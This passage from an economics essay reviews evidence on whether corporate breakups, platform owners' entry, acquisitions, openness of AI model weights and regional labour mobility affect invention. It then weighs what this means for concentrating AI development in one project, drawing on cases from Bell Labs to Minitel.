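Dispersion is zero if all the patents are the same, and unlike a count of active categories, it does not rise merely because people file more patents. It rose after 1952 in the technologies that the breakup affected. The three successors kept working in the same broad fields, but the content of their patents became less similar. For example, all three invested heavily in plastics and synthetic fibres but often developed different products. If they had simply duplicated each other's work, their patents should have stayed as similar as before or become more so. There is little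 reason to think the successors just started to describe their work differently, because the main plants already had their own patent offices in the 1930s.

### How far to trust the patents

All four results use patents to measure invention, but competition can change how often people patent as well as how often they invent. A monopolist with no rivals to sue has less need for patents. Poege found signs of this in Germany, where the number of patents jumped as soon as the breakup took effect and their average quality fell. But quality recovered within a few years, and the number of patents stayed high.

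Companies' reported research spending provides a better check on the Bell result. Among 78 companies outside the Bell System, those in telecommunications raised their research spending from about 4 per cent of sales to about 6 per cent in 1983, while similar industries had no such increase. The government also changed the patent system around this time, allowing software patents in 1981 and creating a specialised appeal court in 1982. When Watzinger and Schnitzer exclude patents on software and data processing, the increase in patents is still 16 per cent. So most of the gain was probably real, although the exact share is unknown.

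The more serious worry is about research that patents record badly or not at all. Bell Labs produced information theory and radio astronomy, and a patent count would miss most of the value of either. It could afford such work partly because AT&T was a regulated monopoly with steady income and little fear of rivals. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that work done there between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. One of the Turing Awards went to Yann LeCun. They also quote a 1989 *Fortune* report that AT&T had raised its research budget from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion since the breakup and still spent about a tenth of the lab's budget on basic research.

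This is good evidence that the breakup did not ruin Bell Labs within six or seven years. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the prize-winners worked in an institution that the monopoly had built, and the patent data end in 1990. If competition slowly pushed the laboratory towards shorter-term research, the lost discoveries would have come in the following decades, so a comparison of patents in the 1980s could not detect the loss.

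There are also very few cases, and they are not a random sample of dominant firms. Courts broke up Bell and Standard Oil because the companies had used a physical bottleneck to keep rivals out, so removing it was especially likely to help. Ederer stresses that the IG Farben study does not show that breaking up a dominant company is always good for innovation. Poege himself warns that a policy of repeated breakups might discourage investment, even if each breakup worked well.

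The gains may also go abroad. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that the United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988, as foreign companies won customers that Bell had once kept for itself. This was hardly a problem for consumers, but a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of China in AI might not accept more invention overall if much of it happened elsewhere.

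### Several laboratories or one

The two American breakups are more relevant to the companies that supply AI developers, such as cloud providers, than to competition between laboratories. Schnitzer and Watzinger say that their result applies to today's technology companies if those companies control an essential facility, use it to exclude competitors, and face other firms that are ready to enter. A cloud company that builds its own models could control such a facility and has an obvious motive to exclude rival developers. But Google and Amazon rent compute to Anthropic and own part of the company, whereas Bell did not let rivals connect telephones to its network. Separating cloud companies from model development would therefore probably increase invention less than the Bell breakup did, unless cloud companies started refusing to serve rivals.

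The breakup of IG Farben is the closest match to the choice between several AI laboratories and one. It replaced a single research organisation with three that pursued similar goals, and merging today's AI laboratories would do the opposite. IG Farben had at least 25 research laboratories before the war, so it could in principle have tried many different approaches by itself, as people hope a single AI project would. Yet research became more varied after the split, which supports LeCun's suspicion that common management makes researchers think alike.

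The comparison with AI is weakest on the two points that mattered most in the case for scale. IG Farben's successors inherited working laboratories, and a chemist at Bayer did not need IG Farben's whole budget to test a new fibre, whereas an AI laboratory with a quarter of the compute cannot train the same model. The chemical companies also learned a great deal from each other. Patents are published, and each successor received a free licence to IG Farben's existing patents. If Poege is right that the gains came largely from ideas spreading between companies, splitting an AI project into several secretive ones might produce much smaller gains.

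A single national AI project with a ban on outside frontier training would also be more concentrated than IG Farben, Bell or Standard Oil ever was. IG Farben held 37 per cent of the patents in the average technology that its breakup strongly affected, so many other companies already knew the field and could respond. The AI project would leave nobody in that position, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how much invention would be lost.

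## Invention by outsiders on platforms that one firm controls

Most dominant technology companies have not been broken up, and many of them rely on outsiders for new ideas. Apple wrote only a tiny fraction of the apps that people run on an iPhone. The iPhone's operating system is a platform, and economists call the outside firms that build products on it complementors. AI models have become platforms too, because many companies sell software that passes its users' requests to a model owned by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even if only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, outsiders could still invent plenty of products that use them, but that depends on how the models' owners treat those outsiders.

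### What a platform gives and takes away

A platform saves developers from building everything themselves. Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, gives the example of ARKit, a set of tools Apple released in 2017. ARKit let developers place virtual objects in a camera's view of a room without writing their own computer-vision software.

The paper's title refers to what a platform's owner can take away from outside developers. Apple once copied the functions of Watson, an independent search app, into its own program, Sherlock, and developers still call this "sherlocking". The owner can also block rival apps from using a platform feature, rank its own products first, or buy the developer.

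Suppose an app would earn V and cost C to build, and the developer thinks there is a probability k that the platform's owner will take those earnings away. The app is worth building if

(1 − k) × V > C

If V is 10 and the app would cost 20 to build without a platform, nobody builds it. If the platform cuts the cost to 4, developers will build it as long as k is below 60 per cent. A platform with a fairly predatory owner can therefore lead to more invention than having no platform, though less than one whose owner leaves developers alone.

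Most studies compare the parts of a platform that the owner entered with the parts it left alone. This measures the harm or benefit from the owner's entry, but not how much outsiders would have invented without the platform, or with three competing platforms to choose from.

### When Google and Apple release their own apps

Developers may react before a platform's owner starts competing with them. To measure this, Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, treated Apple's releases as a warning of what Google might do. They found 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple released something that competed with outside developers. Google entered the same area in 84 per cent of them, usually after Apple, so an Android developer who saw Apple release a podcast app could reasonably expect one from Google.

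Wen and Zhu studied three such cases: flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a phone to a single app. Compared with other developers in the same category, the threatened developers cut innovation on the affected apps by 5.1 per cent and raised their prices by 1.8 per cent. They also updated their other apps 4 per cent more and released 3 to 10 per cent more new ones. An earlier version of the study, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (Wen and Zhu, 2016), found that innovation on the affected apps fell further after Google entered the market.

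So the threat moved invention elsewhere, and total invention may not have fallen. Wen and Zhu point out that many of the apps already did much the same thing, so some of the lost work might have been wasteful. While other developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps, developers of popular apps increased it by 7.8 per cent. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, since a popular app can compete with Google's or attract Google as a buyer.

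Google's release of its Photos app in May 2015 had a more encouraging result. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) used a random sample of 6,620 apps to compare photography apps with similar apps that Google had not challenged. They identified major updates from the developers' release notes. They estimate that after Google's entry, photography apps were 9.6 per cent more likely to get a major update, and developers released more new photography apps.

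Foerderer and colleagues think publicity mattered more than competition. Google Photos made people more interested in photography apps generally, which brought other developers new users and suggestions. Larger and more diversified developers benefited most. The study found little support for the idea that competition forced developers to work harder.

Leyden's study covers far more cases, 22 Apple entries between 2016 and 2021. It treated apps with similar descriptions as competitors, measuring similarity much as Poege did for patents, and compared apps on Apple's store with apps on Google's. After Apple entered a market, about 22 per cent fewer new apps appeared there (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 10 to 33 per cent). A typical market had been gaining three or four apps a month that were good enough to reach a top-200 list, so the drop meant about one fewer a month.

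Existing developers did not leave in detectably greater numbers, and they updated their apps about as often as before. Many started charging, although Apple's product was free. Leyden attributes this to Apple taking the users who want something free, which leaves the other developers with customers willing to pay. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points when Apple built a feature into the operating system, but barely changed when Apple released a separate app. Demand grew for apps that differed from Apple's, but not for the closest substitutes. In many of the 22 markets, Leyden found no detectable effect on most of these measures.

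These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Foerderer and colleagues looked mainly at updates in the three months before and after a surprise entry by a company that had rarely competed with its developers. Leyden counted new apps over nine months, on a platform whose owner was known for copying. An entry can bring existing developers more customers and still discourage new developers from starting. The owner's reputation cannot fully explain the difference, though, because Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023) found in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* that Apple's own apps encouraged innovation by other developers, while Google's did not.

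All these before-and-after comparisons may miss developers who stayed out of a market because they expected Apple to enter it eventually. Those developers would be missing from the data both before and after Apple's entry, so Leyden's 22 per cent could understate the harm.

Some evidence also shows what happens when governments restrain a platform's owner. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, cite research by Thatchenkery and Katila on Microsoft, which owned the dominant operating system for personal computers. After Microsoft's barriers to other firms came down, innovation by firms making complementary products rose sharply, but their profits fell. That is what one would expect if more of them were competing for the same customers.

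The evidence on internet search is mostly about the exclusion of rivals. A US court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. Such payments keep rivals from reaching users, and therefore from getting the queries they need to improve their products. The court did not estimate how many inventions were lost as a result. In 2025 it barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app.

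### Buying a project to end it

In the earlier patent example, a monopolist earned 100, or 130 with a better product. If an entrant brought out that product instead, the entrant earned 60 and the monopolist 40. Suppose finishing the product would cost 50. The entrant would finish it for a profit of 10, but the monopolist wouldn't, because it would spend 50 to earn only an extra 30. It would, however, pay up to 60 to avoid the competition, so it can buy the entrant's project and shelve it. Both companies would then be better off, and customers would go without the product.

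*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for such cases among drug companies. One suspected case involves Questcor, which had the only drug of its kind for a rare form of infant seizure. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, later accused Questcor of thwarting a challenge to its monopoly.

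Drugs suit this research because the public can follow a project's progress whoever owns it. Cunningham and colleagues tracked more than 16,000 projects over about 25 years. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if its buyer already had a drug, or a drug project, that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. Overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue than other acquired projects, although the two groups had progressed similarly before the sale.

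The drop was concentrated where the buyer had most to protect, in markets with few competing drugs and where its patent had a long time left. Overlapping deals clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the FTC. Only 22 per cent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive, which suggests that the buyers were not mainly after the scientists.

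Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the drug industry acquisitions they studied, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end a rival project. Without these acquisitions, the industry's rate of developing projects would be more than 4 per cent higher. They call the net effect on society ambiguous, because the hope of selling to a big company may encourage people to start projects.

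The result may not apply well to software. Jin and colleagues cite a study of 175 acquisitions by five large technology companies, which found that a substantial share of the products were discontinued under their original names. But a buyer can build a start-up's code into its own product, which a drug company cannot do with a half-tested molecule. The code from a discontinued app might therefore have reached more people than the app would have on its own.

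### The dispute over the "kill zone"

An acquisition may affect other start-ups even when the buyer keeps offering the acquired product. The usual view is that big acquisitions encourage investors by showing that they can sell their stakes at a good price. But some venture capitalists say nobody wants to fund a company whose business is close to Google's or Facebook's, an area they call the "kill zone".

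In *Kill Zone*, Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan (2020) offer an explanation based on whether developers adapt their apps to a new platform. Suppose the new platform is worth 1 a year more to each developer than the old one, and the cost of adapting an app is spread evenly across developers from 0 to 10. If developers expect the old platform's owner to buy the new one after a year, only the 10 per cent with costs below 1 will adapt. The others will wait for the buyer to make the new features work with their existing apps. If developers expect the new platform to stay independent for five years, 50 per cent will adapt. A new platform with few apps attracts few customers, so its owner has to sell it for a low price, and investors have less reason to fund the next one.

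They then examined nine software acquisitions by Google and Facebook, each worth over $500 million. Investment in similar start-ups fell afterwards as a share of all software investment. Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, found a similar decline using many more acquisitions. But Bauer and Prado, in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, found no systematic decline. Their data cover 32,367 venture deals between 2010 and 2020, according to ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023). Jin and colleagues found that investment rose.

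| Study | Acquisitions | Venture investment in similar start-ups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zingales and colleagues | 9 by Google and Facebook | Down over 40% in three years, relative to all software |
| Koski and colleagues | Those of six large technology companies, in a study of 742 product markets | Down in the United States and Europe, as was entry by new firms |
| Bauer and Prado | 392 by large technology companies | Up, mainly in the first two quarters |
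| Jin and colleagues | 2,023 by buyers of all kinds | Up, about as much for large technology companies as for others |

Nine acquisitions are too few to establish whether such purchases reduce investment in similar start-ups, and that investment was already falling beforehand. Under the strictest definition of "similar", half of the yearly figures are based on four or fewer companies. Zingales and colleagues did find that investment fell more than it did after other software acquisitions, but they say it would be premature to base antitrust policy on their evidence.

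The study by Jin and colleagues covers many acquisitions, but probably very few by the companies at issue. In earlier work, they found that the five largest technology companies made only 1.42 per cent of purchases of technology firms. At that rate, their sample would include about 29 acquisitions by those five, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Jin and colleagues also disclose that they have consulted for some of the companies covered and that Jin worked at Amazon for a year.

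Timing may explain part of the disagreement. A large purchase draws attention to a field, which could attract money for a few months before people are discouraged by having to compete with the new owner. Bauer and Prado's gains fade after a few quarters, while the other side measured the decline over several years. Koski and colleagues also mention a possible explanation for the decline that doesn't involve fear of competition. Investors may have backed several similar start-ups in the hope that a giant would buy one, then lost interest once it had chosen.

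According to Koski and colleagues, Eisfeld found that the chance of being bought encourages more start-ups to enter software markets but makes them less diverse. Jin and colleagues report Eisfeld's estimate that a ban on buying start-ups would reduce entry by 8 to 20 per cent. If both results are right, a ban would lead to fewer but more diverse start-ups.

Zingales and colleagues' explanation of the kill zone depends on network effects. These are weak for AI models, so the kill zone is probably less of a problem for rival model developers than it was for rival social networks.

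### Building on somebody else's model

An AI start-up may depend on another company's model to run its application, and the model's developer may depend on a cloud company to run the model. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or equity, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

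The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, and make it expensive for a developer to switch cloud providers. The partnerships could also give a cloud company sensitive information about a developer that competes with it. The staff did not conclude that invention had suffered.

Koski and colleagues also mention "quasi-mergers", in which a large company hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. This can remove an independent competitor as thoroughly as an acquisition does. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb many more rivals if the AI boom collapses.

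Companies that build applications on another firm's model risk the owner adding the same feature. Jasper sold an AI writing assistant and was once valued at $1.5 billion. After ChatGPT offered free writing features, Jasper's annual revenue fell from about $120 million in 2023 to about $55 million in 2024, according to TechRadar's *When the model takes away the moat*. The article is an opinion piece by the head of Boltzbit, an AI company, and a single case cannot show how common such losses are. The article also reports that 81 per cent of the American AI start-ups that closed in 2025 were "wrappers and apps", but that figure means little unless we know what share of all AI start-ups were of that kind.

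Jasper's losses do not necessarily mean there was less invention. Its customers could now get a similar service for free, which helps AI spread, and Jasper moved on to more specialised work for businesses, much as the threatened Android developers moved to other apps. Invention suffers when the threat of copying leads people not to build something. If investors expect OpenAI to copy any successful writing tool, they may refuse to fund an unusual one that OpenAI would never have thought of.

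A model's owner may also be unusually able to see what is worth copying. Research that Leyden cites found that Amazon identified outside sellers' successful products and began selling them itself. Cao argues in *Black Box Absorption* (2025) that AI companies could go further, because people type their ideas into a model while they are still working them out. The company may store those conversations and train later models on them, and the inventor would find it very hard to prove where a new feature came from. Cao describes how this could happen but has no data on whether it does. Business contracts that forbid training on a customer's data would reduce the risk, but the owner could still see which applications were growing fastest.

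The owner can also decide who gets its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. PYMNTS reported in November that OpenAI was limiting a cybersecurity model. Such limits have a good safety reason, since these models could also help criminals break into computers. But they can also give large, established companies better tools than those available to the start-ups trying to displace them.

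The harm to invention depends mainly on how long outsiders wait for new models. A start-up that gets an equally good model three months late loses three months, but if the owner's own application team always gets the next model first, the start-up may never catch up in any market the owner enters. Anthropic's short-lived policy of degrading answers for people who seemed to be training rival models was a clearer case of foreclosure, because it was aimed at competitors.

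### When it pays to release the weights

A start-up can avoid some of these dangers by using an open-weight model, which the developer cannot take back or secretly degrade once the start-up has its own copy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A derivative is an adapted version, such as one trained further on medical texts. This count suggests that outsiders can easily experiment with an open model, but it is a poor measure of invention because one person can publish dozens of nearly identical versions.

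Xu and colleagues try to explain when a developer gains from this kind of openness. Their model, revised in November 2026, has an established developer, a company that adapts the developer's AI model for customers, and a rival developer that arrives later. The established developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, from publishing documentation to releasing the weights. Greater openness makes its AI model cheaper to adapt, so the company uses it more. But some of the published tools and methods also make it cheaper to switch to the rival.

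A customer company learns the quirks of the model it already uses, which gives it a reason to stay. Suppose this experience would save the company 3 if it stayed, and full openness would save it 6 if it switched, with partial openness saving proportionally less. If the current model and the alternative are otherwise equally attractive, the developer can be at most half open without losing the customer. If the experience would save 5, the developer can be up to five-sixths open.

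The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, the developer expects to lose it anyway, so the developer opens the model fully to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer learns more, it becomes worth keeping, and the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and opens the model up again, though not completely, because heavy use now will tie the customer to the developer later.

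A law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that had been charging a low fee to win a customer's loyalty could no longer keep that customer, so it might raise the fee. The customer would then do less with the model at first, and this loss can outweigh the later benefit of easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is just as useful with a rival's model.

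The paper also considers a merger between the developer and the customer company. The merged firm no longer charges itself a fee, so it does more to adapt the model, but it can use only its own model, even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits users if learning is strong and can harm them if learning is weak.

The assumption about fees fits some open models poorly. Alibaba charges companies that run Qwen on its cloud, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them elsewhere, which limits what Alibaba can charge. The analysis is more convincing for partly open models, where the developer still controls access, than for models whose weights anyone can use for free.

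Developers do change their minds about openness, as one would expect from the model. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own apps and an online service. OpenAI kept its best models closed and released a separate open-weight family, gpt-oss, in August 2025. A start-up that had built its product on Llama could keep using the old weights but could no longer count on Meta for better ones.

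## Centralised and decentralised innovation in regions and countries

Companies that build on somebody else's platform depend on its owner, but they also need local lenders, suppliers, and employers who let engineers leave to join them. Economists and historians have compared regions and countries where many people made such decisions with those where only a few did. These comparisons are less conclusive than the studies of breakups, because countries differ in many other ways and a writer with a theory can choose countries that support it.

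### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In 1970 there were more than 90,000 high-technology jobs inside Route 128, Boston's ring road, and 60,000 in California's Silicon Valley. Twenty years later Silicon Valley had 265,000 and Route 128 had 150,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*. Both regions had grown through military contracts and university research, and neither had a central planner.

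In *Inside-Out*, Saxenian (1996) attributes the difference to how companies organised their work. The big computer makers of Route 128 designed and made nearly every part themselves, made decisions at the top and kept their work secret. An engineer who left Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the largest of them, became an outcast. Silicon Valley companies bought parts from specialists, and their engineers changed jobs often and swapped news with people at rival firms.

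Two makers of workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers, show how this affected new products. Apollo, on Route 128, pioneered the workstation in 1980 with its own operating system and processor. Sun started in Silicon Valley two years later, used the existing UNIX operating system and bought almost all its components. This let it sell its machines for half Apollo's price and bring out four generations in five years. As late as 1985, Apollo turned down an advanced processor from a Silicon Valley supplier. It then spent 30 per cent of its research budget on developing its own, which was no faster than the one it could have bought two years earlier.

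DEC is a better comparison because it had teams in both regions. Its Palo Alto laboratory developed advanced processors and UNIX software in the early 1980s, but headquarters in Massachusetts ignored them and kept favouring a very profitable older line, much as Arrow's replacement effect would predict. Insiders thought the laboratory's papers did more for Sun than for DEC. Tom Furlong, who ran workstation projects for DEC in both places, said the same job took twice as long in the east, where he had to get everything from inside the company.

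Saxenian rules out lower costs and military cuts as explanations, since land and labour cost more in Silicon Valley, and Route 128's decline began in 1984, when its military contracts were still growing. But Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg argued that Silicon Valley had the luckier speciality, because semiconductors have far more uses than minicomputers. Saxenian (1999), in *Comment on Kenney and von Burg, 'Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence'*, replied that Route 128 had good chip designers too, and that it later lost the market for networking equipment despite a strong start. However, one of the companies that lost that market, Chipcom, had deliberately adopted an open style of organisation, which rather weakens the reply. Boston also recovered, and is now a leading centre of biotechnology.

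Route 128 had many competing companies, so Saxenian's comparison is more about whether people and ideas move between companies than about how many companies there are. Five secretive AI laboratories that each built everything themselves would resemble Route 128, even if they competed fiercely.

### When engineers cannot change jobs

California has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join or found a rival for some time after leaving, while Massachusetts enforced them. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson suggested in 1999 that this legal difference explained the different cultures Saxenian had described. Two regions are too few to test the idea, and Californian employers had other ways to keep employees, such as trade-secret lawsuits and deferred pay.

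Michigan provided a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban as part of a general antitrust reform, apparently without meaning to. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors in Michigan and ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. It counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different organisation.

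After the repeal, the rate at which Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed jobs fell by 19.8 per cent relative to the other states, according to a draft of *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*. The fall was larger for inventors with narrow specialities and for those whose work built mainly on their employer's own patents. The journal version also found that enforcing non-compete agreements reduced mobility.

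This shows that non-competes keep people where they are, but not that they reduce invention. Michigan's patenting stayed close to the level predicted from other states' records until about 1995. But *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that Michigan's technical workers became more likely to switch to another industry, where they earned less, and that fewer of them moved into new types of jobs.

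Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, measured how patenting responded to every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. When a state made the agreements easier to enforce, its patents, weighted by later citations, fell by 16 to 18 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Companies invested more in research when their staff could less easily take it to a rival, as Schumpeter would have expected, but they still produced fewer patents. The loss was twice as large for patents that drew on other companies' work, so the decline was probably due to companies getting less knowledge from outside.

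Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found a fall in innovation. They estimated that corporate patents fell by about 14 per cent within five years. In young fields, such as many areas of software, the fall was 32 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in older ones. The two studies probably share many of the same legal changes, so their findings are only partly independent. Johnson and colleagues found that fewer new businesses formed, but Reinmuth and Rockall found little sign of this and attributed most of the fall in innovation to inventors staying put.

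Inventors moving to more liberal states did not make up for the loss in the country as a whole. Johnson and colleagues compared technologies nationwide by how exposed they were to the legal changes. They estimate that if every state tightened its rules by the average amount, patents in a typical technology would fall by 23 per cent.

This is the strongest evidence about regions, because the researchers did not choose states based on whether they had succeeded or failed. Most of the leading American AI laboratories are in California, and researchers leave them to start rivals, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. If the laboratories merged into a single project and the government banned frontier training elsewhere, the effect would be like an extremely strict non-compete, because a researcher who disagreed with the managers would have nowhere else to do that work.

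### The Soviet decision to copy

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union built up Zelenograd, outside Moscow, as a secret centre for microelectronics. The engineer Boris Malin had brought home an American integrated circuit from a year of study in Pennsylvania. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the industry, put it under a microscope and gave Malin's group three months to copy it exactly, according to a passage from Chris Miller's *Chip War* that CPU Shack (2025) reprints.

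The decision to copy American computers took longer. By the mid-1960s Soviet institutes had designed several machines, including the BESM-6, the Minsk, the Ural and the Vesna. Programs written for one generally would not run on another, and each factory director had his own model to defend. The 1966 national plan called for a single compatible family, which became known as Ryad. V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary project, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that a commission decided in January 1967 that the new machines should reproduce a foreign design exactly. By his account, officials considered French, British and German partners before settling on IBM's System/360 at the end of 1969.

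They had sensible reasons to copy IBM's machines. Soviet engineers had hardly any system software of their own, and an exact copy could run IBM's. Ordinary Soviet bookshops even sold translations of IBM's manuals. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) adds that the BESM-6 had shown that Soviet designs could get close to the best Western machines but not surpass them.

American intelligence analysts also thought the idea was sound. The Office of Economic Research's declassified *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) blamed the programme's troubles on poor components, outdated production methods and a lack of effective direction. Soviet planners had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the analysts expected a few hundred. According to Soviet sources, the programme involved 300,000 people across the Soviet bloc, at a time when the whole American computer industry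 employed about 172,000.

Copying reduced variety. Soviet designers gave up their own computer lines, and Moscow persuaded five East European countries to play down theirs. It also kept Soviet engineers behind, because IBM kept advancing while they copied it. But the shortage of working computers had other causes. Miller told Freethink, in an article carried by Big Think, that American chip makers had a vast civilian market to pay for their research and suppliers around the world, and the Soviets had neither. An American embargo made the shortage worse. A hundred independent Soviet computer companies might have fallen behind too under the same conditions.

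The Soviet Union was also less centralised in practice than on paper. Benjamin Peters, who has studied its failed plans for a national computer network, told CaMP Anthropology that ministries fought one another to protect their own interests. In the United States, state funding and collaboration between researchers produced ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Peters credits "cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists" with creating the first networks. Having many separate decision-makers does little to help an inventor if each can block a project and none gains by helping it.

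### Japan's factories and its software

By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. Frey attributes Japan's success to coordination among its companies, often within large business groups called keiretsu. A manufacturer and a supplier that expect to work together for decades have time to remove one defect or save a few seconds at a time. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes.

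This helped much less once growth moved to software, where making another copy costs almost nothing and the hard part is thinking of the product. In an interview for McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, Frey says that companies in these groups traded largely with each other, so outsiders struggled to enter. In the United States, an antitrust case against IBM helped separate software sales from hardware sales, which made room for companies like Microsoft.

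Saxenian classed much the same supplier relationships as a network, like Silicon Valley's, because large firms shared knowledge with small ones. Japan can hardly be evidence for both sides. Perhaps the groups shared information well among their members but were hard to join, which would suit improving existing products better than creating new kinds. Japan's stall also had causes unrelated to how companies organise research, above all the collapse of share and property prices from 1990. And Nintendo and Sony did very well in video games, which are software.

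Japan also tried a state-directed AI project. In 1982 its trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build AI on specialised parallel computers that ran programs written in formal logic. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted them. American start-ups that sold specialised AI computers mostly failed as well, so the approach was probably a poor choice with or without state direction.

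### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who want a single national AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Each put enormous resources under one authority and reached a very hard goal within a decade.

The Manhattan Project began with known science. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists in several countries soon realised that it might make a bomb possible. When the US Army took over in 1942, the biggest problem was producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium. Nobody knew which method would work, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several at once. One plant separated uranium with magnets, another forced it as a gas through porous barriers, and a third used heat, while reactors made plutonium.

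This is the best example of one organisation making many attempts. The methods relied on different physics, so they were unlikely to fail together (r was low in the earlier formula). Groves also had enough money to give each method a full trial, unlike a laboratory that has to divide a fixed supply of compute. Because one authority owned all the plants, it could combine them. By 1945 uranium went through the heat plant first, then the barriers, then the magnets. Rival companies might never have agreed to this arrangement.

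Parallel work also saved the plutonium bomb. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos discovered that their preferred design, which fired one piece of metal into another, would not work with plutonium. A small group had already spent a year on a different idea, implosion, and the director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around it. The first test succeeded in July 1945.

President Kennedy gave Apollo an even clearer goal in 1961, to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before the decade was out. NASA considered several ways of getting there and chose a separate small landing craft in 1962, partly because an engineer called John Houbolt had gone over his managers' heads to argue for one. The Americans won the race with the more centralised programme. The Soviet effort suffered from rival design bureaus whose chiefs quarrelled over engines and fuel, and its giant Moon rocket failed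 on all four launches.

Concentrated effort works less well when nobody knows what to build. In 1971 President Nixon asked for the same kind of effort against cancer that had put astronauts on the Moon, and Congress provided a lot of money. But scientists did not yet understand what made cells cancerous, and cancer turned out to be many diseases. Treatment has improved over the decades since, but without a single decisive success.

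AI development involves both engineering and exploratory research. Training a larger model of a known design is expensive engineering with a fairly predictable result, so an Apollo-like project might do it well. Finding the next design is more like cancer research, and there is no agreed point at which AI would be finished. A project that reached its goal might also stop there, just as NASA stopped landing people on the Moon after 1972.

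### Minitel

Around 1980, France's state telephone company needed a way to get people to use home terminals when there were no services for them, and nobody would create services until people had terminals. It solved this by giving away terminals, called Minitels, to replace the printed telephone directory. It then billed customers by the minute for the services they used and passed on a share to the firms that ran them.

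Banks, railways, newspapers and many erotic chat providers offered services on Minitel. By the mid-1990s France had over six million terminals and more than 20,000 services, and people had been booking trains from home for a decade. One central decision had spread the technology quickly and left private firms free to invent applications.

But those firms could only add services; they could not change the system. The telephone company controlled the terminal, the network and the billing, and the terminal could show little more than text and crude graphics. On the internet, anyone with a connected computer could try out a new kind of software, as Tim Berners-Lee did with the World Wide Web. French households that already had a Minitel also had less reason to go online. The company closed Minitel in 2012.

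Minitel's free terminals and closed design explain its rise and fall better than state ownership does. Britain's Prestel also came from a state telephone monopoly, but customers had to pay for the equipment, and it never reached 100,000 subscribers. The internet, which grew out of ARPANET, a US government project, later overwhelmed CompuServe and Prodigy, private American services that controlled their systems much as Minitel did. A state-run AI project could likewise spread one good model to everybody quite fast, but outsiders could take it in new directions only if the project let them alter it.

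### China's recentralisation and DeepSeek

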